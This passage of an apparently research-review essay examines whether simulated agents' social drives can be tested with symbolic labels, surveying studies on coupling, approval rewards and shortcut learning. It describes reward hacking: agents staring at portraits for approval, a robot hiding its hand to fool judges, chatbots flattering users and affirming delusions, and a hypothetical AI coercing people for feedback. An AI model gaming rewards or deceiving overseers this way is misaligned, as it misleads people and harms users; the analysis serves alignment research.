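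The Possessor receives its own expression in the same format as the Partner's, so it never has to match the feeling of smiling to the sight of another's smile. The simulation also identifies which five numbers belong to the Partner, so the Possessor never has to detect that the Partner is present.

### Cutting the connection

A controller that doesn't learn at all makes the difference between observing and coupling easier to inspect. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, wrote one by hand. It simulates the possible sequences of actions, predicts its own internal state after each, and picks the sequence with the best score. The score contains no bonus for the partner's welfare. The partner can affect it only through the controller's own distress:

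distress = own shortfall + λ × partner's shortfall

A shortfall is how far an agent's energy is below its target level, and λ is the strength of the coupling.

Sanyal's simplest world lasts a single step. The agent has one piece of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner's energy is 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the agent eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it on when λ is higher. In tests with λ set to 0.95, coupled agents always passed the food on, while uncoupled agents never did, even with access to the partner's energy. Passing the food on left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

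The second world is a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. The uncoupled agent collected the food and ate it, while the coupled agent carried it across and handed it over at step 9. The help rates were again exactly 0 and 1. They stayed the same under 64 random seeds, but the worlds contain no randomness, so the repeats only confirmed that the program does the same thing each time.

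The 0.91 threshold for helping isn't general either, because it depends on how hungry the two agents are and on what the food does for them. In Yoshida and Man's first world, the corresponding figure was about 0.1, at least for the immediate reward. In Sanyal's corridor, a λ of 0.25 was enough when staying alive used little energy. When Sanyal made it use more and changed how much energy the food supplied, no tested λ up to 1 saved the partner in time.

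Sanyal then damaged the controller in two ways, by switching the coupling off and by replacing the partner's energy with an incorrect value. Each change reduced the help rate from 1 to 0 in both worlds, whereas a sham change that left the coupling intact had no effect. The replacement test shows that adding an arbitrary number to the agent's distress isn't enough to produce helping.

This result is compatible with the partial success of Yoshida and Man's untrained decoders, which also gave wrong values. A random decoder's output still depends on the partner being observed, so its errors are consistent, whereas Sanyal's replacement broke the link to the partner's real energy.

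Sanyal doesn't conclude from the observing agents' failure that observation can never lead to helping in a richer system. In this controller, the partner's state can affect a decision only through the coupling, so with λ at zero, nothing the agent observed could have led it to help. Sanyal also makes no claim about empathy or consciousness.

Yoshida and Man's observing agents failed for a slightly different reason. Their policies received the Partner's energy and could have learned to act on it, but the reward gave them almost no incentive to do so. Neither failure is very surprising. People often help because they expect a favour in return or don't want to look selfish, and an agent with motives like these could make good use of an observed need without any coupling.

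### Pointing, written as an integer

A pointing gesture needs more interpretation than hunger on a scale from −1 to 1, even when both are given as numbers. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built a collection of grid worlds modelled on experiments with young children. A learning agent has to interact with a scripted peer to get an apple.

The agent sees the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. Seven integers describe the peer: its object type, its position, its colour, whether it is cooperative or competitive, which way it is looking, which way it is pointing, and its last action. The gaze and pointing directions are relative to the agent, so a 1 means "to the agent's left". A pointing value of 0 means the peer isn't pointing. This is an unusually pure symbolic encoding, since it even labels the peer as cooperative or competitive.

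In one experiment, the peer waits for eye contact and then points at one of two objects. Using the correct object releases the apple, while using the other blocks it for good. The agent trained on boxes, switches, levers, marbles and generators. It also practised opening a single door with no peer present. The researchers then tested it with two doors and a peer pointing at one of them.

The agent succeeded in 95.2% of the training worlds but 45.2% of the tests with doors, which is no better than guessing. It could open doors and had followed pointing gestures to five other kinds of object, but it didn't combine the two skills. The result was similar when the peer named the colour of the right object, or said "hot" and "cold" as the agent moved.

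Perception errors can't explain these failures, because the simulator gave the agent the exact pointing direction. The agent had apparently learned what pointing meant for each familiar object, but not a general meaning it could apply to new ones. So even with a perfect label for a gesture, an agent can still have substantial difficulty interpreting it.

Two more experiments tested gaze and attention. In one, the peer named a random colour before making eye contact and the correct colour afterwards. The agent didn't learn to reliably ignore the first cue, perhaps because a random choice between two colours is right half the time. In the other, the agent earned a reward for eating an apple only when the peer couldn't see it. It did better than an agent that received no information about the peer, so it made some use of the peer's position and gaze, but it did worse than an agent that had the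 room to itself.

These were small networks that learned from scratch. Kovač and colleagues also turned some of the worlds into text and gave them to GPT-4, a language model released that year. After seeing a few worked examples with boxes, it succeeded in 75% of 20 worlds where the peer named the right box. When the examples with a peer used other objects, its success rate was 55%. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

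### Approval without a face

A number can also stand for the other person's verdict on the agent. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a caregiver who only sends a social reward, a single number that is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. They asked what happens to the agent's behaviour after the caregiver leaves.

The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. It received a small penalty for each step forward, and the caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver disappeared. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon stopped going to the square, since it was still penalized for moving and no longer got a reward for arriving.

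Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. Once the caregiver had gone, this network supplied the reward, and the agent kept reaching the square as reliably as if the caregiver were still there. After training on grids with one obstacle, the agent also improved on grids with five by practising with only this internal reward, and did almost as well as an agent with a real caregiver.

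The quality of the internal network mattered a lot. When the network was trained on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent found looping paths that earned plenty of internal reward but never led to the square.

In the last experiment, the agent could help a second player by moving a boulder that blocked the player's path to its goal. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the player reached the goal. The agent learned to move the boulder, and with the internal network it kept doing so after the caregiver left.

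Here the agent helped without any coupling. It received no information about how the other player felt and had only learned that a certain outcome brings a reward. Coupling is therefore only one way to make a simulated agent helpful. The alternative needs a caregiver who already knows which outcomes deserve approval, and an agent that can tell when she approves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner supplied both. Their agent learned a lot about what earns approval but nothing about what an approving person looks or sounds like, so for the approving-look reward, their work covers only what happens after the agent recognises the smile.

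### The aintelope project

Unlike these groups, the volunteer project aintelope set out to test Byrnes's theory. It began in 2022 with a plan to build simulated agents that follow his framework, give them a few instincts, and see whether they would behave prosocially. The team had collected more than 60 candidate instincts by the time it announced the project.

Its first status report, which covers 2023 and early 2024, contains no experimental results on social instincts. In that period, the team held hackathons, worked on a simulated savanna and on agents with several instincts, and obtained Foresight Institute funding for two members.

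The two funded members, Pihlakas and Pyykkö, later published a set of test worlds in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024). The worlds are simple grids in which agents must, for example, eat enough without overeating or avoid using up a food supply. In the one social world, two agents share a food tile that only one can use at a time, and each agent gets a cooperation score whenever the other eats.

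That score rewards sharing directly, so the world is unsuitable for testing a social instinct. An agent that did well would have shown only that it could learn to share when rewarded for it.

The learning agents did badly. A later revision of the paper tested three standard learning algorithms on layouts that changed from episode to episode. On food sharing, the algorithms scored between about −90 and −82, while random moves scored −87 and hand-written rules scored 41.5. With a fixed layout, the best learner scored −3.6. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, scored about 11 on a changing layout, but in only one trial.

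These scores probably have little to do with cooperation. On the changing layouts, the same three algorithms did no better than random moves at keeping a lone agent's food intake within limits, so they are a poor test of whether agents will share.

### What a world of numbers can test

Symbolic worlds are good for testing the connections inside an agent. A researcher can test whether a particular connection leads to helping, how much the helper loses by helping, and whether the helping stops when the connection is cut. Because Sanyal's agent received its partner's state as numbers, a failure to help could only mean that the coupling was too weak. If the agent had been looking at rendered faces, it might also have failed to help because it couldn't recognise a hungry face.

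Researchers can also use numeric input to show that a problem isn't perceptual. In the pointing experiment, for example, rendering the peer's arm would have made the task harder and hidden the reason for the failure.

These worlds leave out how an agent would learn to read its partner correctly, which seems to matter a lot. Among Yoshida and Man's agents with both coupling and observation, those with an untrained decoder survived less than half as long as those with a trained one, and their decoding task was easier than reading faces. An agent that sometimes misjudged whether its partner was hungry might overfeed it or let it starve.

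The designers also decided in advance which fact about the partner mattered. Energy had its own channel, unmixed with anything else about the partner. A caregiver's face reflects many things at once, such as tiredness, a remembered joke and the sun in her eyes, and only some of them should affect the agent's drive.

Some of this could be tested without rendering faces. Yoshida and Man could give the Partner a slightly different expression network from the Possessor's, so that the two show hunger differently, and gradually increase the difference until the helping stops.

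## Can a social drive be satisfied too easily under either encoding?

In Yoshida and Man's first food-sharing world, the Possessor could end its Partner's hunger only by passing it food. An approving look is easier to get. People smile at jokes, television and each other, so an agent that earns reward from smiles may find ways to collect them without doing anything the caregiver approves of. Labels turn a smile into a number that the agent only has to increase, but most of the same tricks work with pixels, which also make some new ones possible.

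### Ways to collect approving looks

If the code for the approving-look reward reads the caregiver's gaze and expression from the simulator, the agent can collect the reward without her approval. It can step in front of a television she is smiling at, or stand in a doorway she needs to use so that she has to look at it, perhaps while still smiling about something else. If the script makes her happy for a minute whenever her phone rings, the agent can learn to ring the phone and then wait where she will look.

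The formula has loopholes too. It allows 17 centimetres of leeway at two metres but about 44 at five metres, so an agent can stay in the caregiver's gaze more easily from across the room. It also compares only directions and ignores obstacles, so an agent behind a cupboard could collect approving looks from a caregiver who couldn't see it.

Giving the policy pixels closes none of these loopholes, because the reward code would still pay for the same events.

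Suppose the reward code also has to work from the agent's camera, using a detector that responds to a smiling face turned toward the viewer. The cupboard trick no longer works, but the others do, and the agent can also use decoys. A portrait whose subject looks straight ahead seems to look at the viewer from almost anywhere in the room. A recording of the caregiver's last smile would also work, as would a mirror if the agent has a face that can smile.

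A decoy can give an agent much more reward than a person can. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in which it sees an approving look. A helpful agent that sees one in 5% of steps gets 50. An agent that spends 20 steps walking to a portrait and then stares at it gets 980.

### Three faults

Three different faults are involved here, and each needs a different remedy:

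| Fault | With exact labels in the reward | With a detector on rendered input | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the reward pays for something other than approval | Yes | Yes | Make the caregiver smile for reasons unrelated to the agent |
| Fooled detector: something that isn't an approving person sets off the reward | No | Yes, if the agent can find or create a decoy | Hang up a portrait |
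| Missing errors: the signal is always right, so the test never shows how the agent copes when it's wrong | Yes | No, though a very clean simulated face may cause few errors | Replace the label with a real detector |

Replacing labels with pixels helps with only one of the three faults. It doesn't correct the wrong target, because a perfect smile detector would still reward the agent for standing in front of the television. It also makes it possible to fool the detector, which can't happen when the reward is based on exact labels. Pixels do help with missing errors, but that fault comes from the labels being exact, and a designer could make them less so. Unlike the other two faults, missing errors don't make the agent's reward too easy to get, but they may lead the researcher to overrate the drive.

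Labels can even make a wrong reward target easier to fix. The simulator runs the caregiver's script, so it can record why she is smiling, which a camera can't do. The designer could then reward only smiles that the agent's own behaviour caused. The agent could still earn reward by ringing the phone to make her smile, so the designer would have to decide which causes count.

### A hand in front of the camera

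A well-known case of a fooled judge comes from a simulated robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm that learns its reward function from people. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm looks for a reward function that explains these choices and trains the agent on it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to make.

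Another robot, meant to grasp objects, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges estimate depth.

The robot produced the misleading view with its own hand, without anyone having placed a decoy in that world. It misled people, who see much better than a simple face detector but had only one camera angle. An agent that can roll its camera might fool a crude smile detector in a similar way, because an upside-down frown looks like a smile. The robot's simulator knew where the hand and the object were, so an exact label for "hand touching object" would have exposed the robot's trick immediately.

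A detector that reads text can be fooled too. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to be a better companion, partly with a reward model that classified lines as human or machine-written. When they trained the reward model on single lines without the rest of the conversation, it relied too much on style, and the chatbot produced replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. The team calls this a typical form of reward hacking. They then added whole conversations to the reward model's training data. In some of these, they swapped the user's last message with one from another conversation, so that the reward model had to assess whether each reply fitted instead of relying on style.

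### Learning from real faces

Two older studies let agents learn from the faces of real people. They show what happens when the information comes from a face, although neither gave the agent a live reward for a smile.

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) describes a simulated task motivated by artificial limbs. The agent had to choose a grip, move toward an object and grasp it, but only the user knew which grip was right. If the agent chose the wrong one, the user pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. The agent received no other reward, positive or negative.

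One version of the agent received the identities of the object and the current grip. The other instead received the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, tracked by a webcam. It learned to predict future reward from these points, so the face served as an observation, while the reward itself came from the button.

In the hardest test, all 15 objects were new and the agent had five grips to choose from. Over five runs, the version without the face needed an average of 623.6 button presses, and the version with the face needed 137.4. The version with the face had learned to keep switching grips until the user gave a "go ahead" expression. In the easiest settings, with only two grips, the version without the face did better.

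That is a sensible way to use a helpful face, but the agent had no information about grips, so it learned nothing about them and would need the user's face again for every future object. The study also provides little evidence about mistakes in the face signal, because it had a single, well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked for simple, repeatable expressions that were easy to tell apart. An accidental smile at the wrong moment would presumably have made the hand move forward with the wrong grip.

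The faces in Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, were much harder to work with. The team invited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam to train an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*. A camera filmed the visitors as they pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also count, although only the key presses did, and showed some how their friends' or relatives' agents were doing.

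Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to guess from two seconds of video which key the visitor had pressed. They tested it on people it hadn't been trained on. Guessing at random gives about 50%:

| What visitors experienced | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would count | 70% |
| Competing with their group | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the guesses were wrong. Visitors who thought their faces mattered also moved them more, which accounted for part of the improvement. The analysis left out 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum.

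Li and colleagues then trained new agents on the recorded games, replacing each key press with the network's prediction of it. In the first three groups, these agents did only a little better than agents that received random feedback. In the last group, they reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the visitors' actual key presses. This is close to a direct comparison of exact labels with labels read from a face, and the prediction errors cut the score by about half.

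However, the experiment couldn't show whether agents would game the smile signal. The new agents learned from recordings of other agents' games, so they had no chance to discover what made a visitor smile and then do more of it. Li and colleagues considered a live test premature, partly because someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rewarding those smiles would again give the agent the wrong target, even with a more accurate network.

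### Paying a chatbot for the user's mood

Chatbots can now be trained live on their users' moods, though the users are simulated. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), one language model played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The chatbot saw only the conversation, and its reward was the final score divided by 100.

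This raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with 100 new scenarios. The share of conversations that ended with the user in the best possible mood rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 points fell from 76% to 9%. The model's math performance hardly dropped, and its score on everyday chat, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

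The reward here is an exact label. The score defines the simulated user's mood, so no detector can get it wrong, and any shortcut to the reward must come from choosing the wrong target. A user can end a chat in a good mood without having received good support. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that sympathy has the same weakness in people, who may help someone feel better now in a way that leaves that person worse off later.

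Wang and colleagues checked whether the model was gaming its score by writing longer replies. They found that high scores didn't simply come from length, and concluded that the model had become genuinely empathetic. But the model could have found other shortcuts. By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing, so it's hard to tell whether the model learned to comfort people or only to get high scores from DeepSeek-V3. However, the researchers cite earlier evidence that these emotion scores correlate strongly with established psychological measures of empathy.

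Flattery seems a more likely shortcut than length. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user wanted to hear that they weren't at fault, and in another 57 they wanted praise for something they had done, so agreement or praise was the right answer by design for about a quarter of the users. Flattering everyone should still have lost the model points, because 132 other users wanted a critical analysis or help reflecting on their own behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses the hidden wish.

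During training, the model used more praise and more "deep empathy". The researchers' definition of deep empathy includes recognising what the user really wants, but also agreeing with the user's view while talking about oneself, and telling one's own story. A language model would have to invent such a story. The published totals don't separate these behaviours, so the rise in deep empathy could be partly a rise in agreement and made-up anecdotes.

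One remedy is a user who is harder to please. Wang and colleagues tried one who never revealed the hidden wish and warmed only to replies that addressed it. This user responded well to 33% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the standard user. Chatbots trained with the harder user were worse than those trained with the standard one, even when the harder user did the grading (44.7 compared with 59.6). The researchers suspect that the harder user gave too little positive feedback for a weak model to learn from.

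In the later *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose which kinds of user the chatbot trained with, favouring those it satisfied about half the time. This raised a newer small model's score on the same benchmark from 53.87 to 79.24, 7.23 points more than training on all kinds equally. They kept the language model that played the user unchanged, because one that learned alongside the chatbot might become too easy to please, which would raise the reward without improving the chatbot. They also used DeepSeek-V3 only for training and other models for evaluation, which removes one doubt about the earlier result.

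*EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each reply that makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome, so the chatbot can learn which replies helped. The reward could also discourage a reply that hurts at first and helps later, such as telling someone that they owe a friend an apology.

*PERM* (2026) uses several judges instead of one mood. It combines three empathy scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25. A separate "bystander" judge subtracts points for poor or padded replies. A chatbot can't make up for one serious failing with high scores elsewhere, but it could still exploit a weakness that all the judges share.

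None of these systems has clearly been shown to game its emotion score, though checks so far have been limited. The evidence is stronger for chatbots trained on people's ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward models come to favour replies that mirror the user's opinions, so the chatbot learns to agree because agreeing reliably scores well. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, argues that such training teaches models to confuse support with endorsement. It cites reports of frightened users whose chatbots kept affirming their delusions when they needed a mundane explanation. The target was wrong in these cases even though the raters and users were real people and no simulator labels were involved.

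### Who gets sympathy

Humans presumably have detectors and learned predictors instead of labels, and according to Byrnes they make errors in both directions. A false positive is sympathy for something that doesn't warrant it. *Social drives 1* mentions worrying about the welfare of teddy bears, and Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. A false negative is a lack of sympathy for someone who warrants it, such as a slave owner's indifference to the people he enslaved.

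Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to a suffering person:

- You aren't thinking about them.
- You are, but not as a person. You may be concentrating on a deformity instead of the face, or see them as a kind of machine.
- You see them as an enemy, which turns their suffering into something pleasant.
- They seem unimportant to you.
- You believe that they are fine.

These failures can be useful to the person who has them. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to help, but also a reason to look away or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps looking. He suggests that people do so partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, because anxiety holds their attention involuntarily, and because they feel love for other people and interest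 in them.

Suppose an agent's reward code reads the caregiver's mood from the simulator and gives −1 whenever she is sad. The agent loses the point even if it turns away from her, so its only option is to cheer her up. It might seem compassionate, but only because the test left out the easiest way to avoid the penalty. This seems to me the most serious case of missing errors, because a detector that the agent can switch off by turning around would change which behavior the reward favors, while occasional detection failures would just add some noise.

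Exact labels also rule out pretence. Byrnes observes that if I care about your well-being, you can manipulate me by looking miserable. A simulated partner could learn to exaggerate its hunger if the agent sees only its expression, but not if its true energy level feeds directly into the agent's drive.

A portrait may not satisfy the circuit Byrnes proposes. The face might set off the social attention reflex, but the reward depends on what the agent believes the other party feels, and an agent that learns to predict its surroundings should discover that portraits never react. But some people feel sorry for teddy bears even though they know teddy bears have no feelings. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the boundary between what people care about and what they don't as partly learned and partly motivated. Nearly everyone cares about family members and nobody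 cares about bacteria, but people differ over flies, and someone may start to care about bees because their friends do. A researcher could hang a portrait in the simulated room and see whether the agent loses interest after learning that the portrait never moves.

### Learning a reward's mistakes

Whether an agent ends up in front of the portrait also depends on how it trains. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes training as a process that makes an agent's motivations match its reward function more and more closely. If the process goes too far, the motivations also match the reward function's errors. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that learns that human feedback is part of its reward, and kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback.

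Early in training, the agent in the simulated room might learn that being near the caregiver is good, which is roughly what the designer wanted. Later, it learns that only smiles produce reward, that smiles at the television also produce it if the agent stands in the right place, and that the portrait always does. As the agent gets better at predicting its reward, it becomes a worse companion for the caregiver.

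The same process adds to Byrnes's worry that an AI will learn to seem honest instead of being honest. The AI may be honest on only some of the occasions when a person approves of it, but the person expresses approval on all of them. Byrnes expects a desire for people's immediate approval to lead to sycophancy, and a desire for their eventual approval to lead to brainwashing instead.

One possible solution is to stop adjusting the agent's motivations before it reaches the portrait. Byrnes thinks this can help, but that stopping all such learning at a fixed time is too crude. It also works only if the agent meets the caregiver first, since an agent that found the portrait first might stay attached to the portrait instead.

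An agent may also avoid a decoy without any such intervention. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they judge plans by what they already value, and becoming an addict looks bad by that standard. An agent that plans ahead and already values the caregiver's company might stay away from the portrait for the same reason. Agents that learn by trial and error have less protection, since they will probably end up in front of the portrait by accident, and the reward will then train them to seek it out.

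The length of training can therefore change the result. An agent that seems affectionate when a researcher stops training early may end up staring at a wall if training continues ten times longer.

### Can designers make labels fail?

Labels don't have to be exact. A designer could easily make them noisy, delay them, or hide them when the caregiver's face is out of view, but these three changes have very different effects.

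Random noise changes surprisingly little. Suppose the simulator flips the reward, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, with probability ε at each step. If the correct reward is r, the agent's average reward is

ε + (1 − 2ε) r

With ε at 0.1, an approving look gives an average reward of 0.9, and anything else gives 0.1. Approving looks are still the best thing to pursue, so in episodes of fixed length the ideal behaviour doesn't change, but the agent needs more experience to find it. In the museum study, a face reader that was right 78% of the time would shrink an average signal of 1 to 0.56 if its errors were random. One that was right 66% of the time would shrink it to 0.32. The agents there had a limited number of recorded key presses to learn from, which may be why the errors hurt them so much.

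A decoy such as a portrait differs from random noise because it produces an error in the same place every time, so the agent can seek it out. Real faces can also produce consistent errors. For example, a museum visitor who laughed whenever Mario fell into a pit would be training him to fall into pits.

Delay mostly makes it harder to tell which action earned the smile. To account for this, Li and colleagues used a method that spreads each key press over the preceding moments, according to how long people usually take to react. Like noise, delay means the agent needs more experience, but the best behaviour stays roughly the same.

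Hiding the label when the caregiver's face is out of view matters more, because the agent can then stop the penalty for her sadness by turning around. A researcher could add a learned predictor that keeps the penalty going while a sad caregiver is behind the agent, and check whether the agent goes to help her. This would test an important part of Byrnes's account without rendered faces.

Designers can put decoys into a symbolic world too. A doll could send the reward code the same "face present" and "happy" signals as a person, while the agent's observations let it tell the two apart. With more work, designers could measure how often a real detector mistakes various objects for smiling people and copy those error rates into the labels.

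The designer has to think of each decoy in advance. Error rates from a real detector cover only the views it has already been tested on, and an agent in training will look for views that earn more reward. A designer listing decoys for the grasping robot might well have included a photograph of a hand holding an object but could easily have missed an empty hand in front of the camera.

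## Does a ready-made cue stop an agent from learning to perceive people?

An agent that receives "caregiver in view" = 1 as an input doesn't have to work out from faces, voices and footsteps that the caregiver is there. Training changes a network only to the extent that its outputs are wrong. If the label is enough to make them right, training won't teach the agent to recognize other signs of a person, and it may fail to notice the caregiver when the label is missing or doesn't apply.

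### Footsteps behind a wall

Suppose a learned predictor has to reproduce the output of a person detector, which is 1 when the caregiver is in view and 0 otherwise. She is in view half the time. The predictor has two inputs. One is an exact copy of the detector's output, which the designer has added to the agent's observation as a label. The other is the sound of footsteps, which agrees with the detector 80% of the time, both when she is in view and when she is not.

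A linear predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

prediction = a × copy + b × footsteps

With a = 1 and b = 0, the prediction is always exactly right, and any other weights produce some errors, so training settles on those weights. If the caregiver then walks behind a wall, the agent can still hear her, but the detector no longer registers her. The copy is therefore 0, so the prediction is also 0 and the agent doesn't react to her.

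Remove the copy, let the predictor add a constant, and the best fit (the one with the smallest average squared error) becomes

prediction = 0.2 + 0.6 × footsteps

The predictor now outputs 0.8 for footsteps alone. It has become less accurate, since it outputs 0.2 for silence instead of 0, but it responds to a person who is out of view.

How the footstep weight changes also depends on which input the agent learns from first. If both weights start at 0 and training adjusts them in small steps (without the constant), both rise at first, because both inputs tend to go with the right answer. The footstep weight peaks at about 0.34, then falls back towards 0 as the agent comes to rely on the copy. It takes about 14 times as long to fall below 0.01 as it took to reach its peak, so a researcher who tested the agent early might conclude that it had learned to listen for people. But if the agent had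 learned to rely on the copy before it heard footsteps, the footstep weight would stay at 0, because there would be no error left to correct.

The problem is using the same label as both an input to the predictor and its teaching signal. A designer can avoid this by sending the label to the instinct circuit, using it there as the teaching signal, and keeping it out of the predictor's inputs. The predictor then outputs 0.8 for footsteps, and that output can trigger the social reaction even when the detector does not fire, as in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

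Replacing the label with pixels doesn't fully solve the problem. If the detector computes its output from the camera image, a large enough network could learn the same computation and ignore footsteps. It would have learned to recognise a face, but it would still miss the caregiver behind the wall. One way around this is to train the network to predict the detector's output a few seconds later. The current image often isn't enough to predict that, so hearing footsteps approach the door would help.

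The predictor may also need to stop learning while the caregiver is out of sight, as Byrnes's circuit does when it relies on its own prediction. Otherwise, each time the agent hears her without seeing her, it learns that footsteps can mean nobody is there. If it heard footsteps as often with nobody in view as with the caregiver in view, its response to them would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

### Noise, light and shock

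Animals sometimes ignore a redundant cue in much the same way. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, describes experiments with hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. From time to time a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. Rats that had learned to fear the signal pressed less while it was on, which Kamin measured with a ratio:

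presses during the signal ÷ (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing completely. Kamin then tested three groups, each with 8 to 20 rats, with a light on its own:

| First stage | Second stage | Median ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
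| None | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The first two groups had the same eight trials with the light, but only the second learned to fear it. The rats that already feared the noise reacted to the light almost exactly like rats that had never been shocked after seeing it. Psychologists call this blocking. Blocking also occurred when the noise and light were swapped.

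On the first trial with the light added, the rats' median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so they had noticed a change. This counted against Kamin's suspicion that the noise held their attention so completely that they didn't notice the light. Other rats, trained on the noise in the same way, experienced the noise and light together *without* a shock. After one such trial, their ratio was 0.31, compared with 0.02 for rats that had heard the noise alone without a shock. The rats learned about the light very quickly when it carried information that the noise didn't.

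Blocking differs slightly from the footsteps example because it depends on earlier training with one of the cues. In Kamin's experiments, rats that experienced the noise and light together from the start always learned something about both. The label needs no earlier training because it is more reliable than the footsteps, whereas the noise and light predicted the shock equally well.

Blocking may also not be robust. Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments with rats and mice. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, defends the original finding. In ten of the experiments both signals were sounds, so learning about one could have carried over to the other. In three others the comparison animals hadn't learned to fear the added signal either, so there was no learning to block. These objections seem reasonable to me, but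 they also mean blocking depends on fairly particular conditions, so I wouldn't rely on it to predict what a simulated agent will do.

### Shortcuts in neural networks

The evidence from neural networks is more direct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions, and mentions blocking as a related phenomenon. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions and ignore their appearance.

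Geirhos and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, is one reason networks tend to stop learning once they have found a simple cue that works.

Deleting the obvious cue doesn't always help. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names didn't fix it, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Deleting "caregiver in view" could fail in the same way if the simulator sets the gaze vector to zeros whenever the caregiver is out of sight. The agent could then use any non-zero value in that vector to tell that she is in view.

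LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small network with two ways to find the right answer. The true rule was whether two of its inputs were the same or different, so neither input was useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, matched the answer in most examples. They proved that if exceptions are rare enough, the network learns the shortcut first, and that this suppresses the true rule even with enough data to learn that rule in isolation. The network then gets almost all the ordinary examples right and almost all the exceptions wrong.

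In their simulations with more exceptions, the network still relied on the shortcut at first, but some of its neurons later picked up the true rule, and it learned to classify the exceptions correctly. Other neurons continued to encode the shortcut.

They also analysed a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the true rule gains strength at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning is more than four times slower. It approaches zero as the exceptions disappear, and an exact label has no exceptions. Footsteps are a simpler cue than a comparison between two inputs, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a small error rate in the label could matter a lot.

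### More inputs, worse behaviour

The harm is easiest to see when an agent learns by imitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the light may learn to brake only when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but is useless on the road. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

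De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake-light thought experiment in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In Pong, for example, a small digit on the screen showed the previous move. The network with the digit predicted the expert's moves better than one without it in recordings it hadn't trained on, but it scored worse when it played the game. Experts often repeat their last action, so copying that action predicts their moves well, but it stops working when the network has to choose every action.

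They also cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where a driving agent that received its own past positions covered about half the distance of one that didn't (144.92 compared with 268.95). Again, the agent with more information had predicted recorded driving better.

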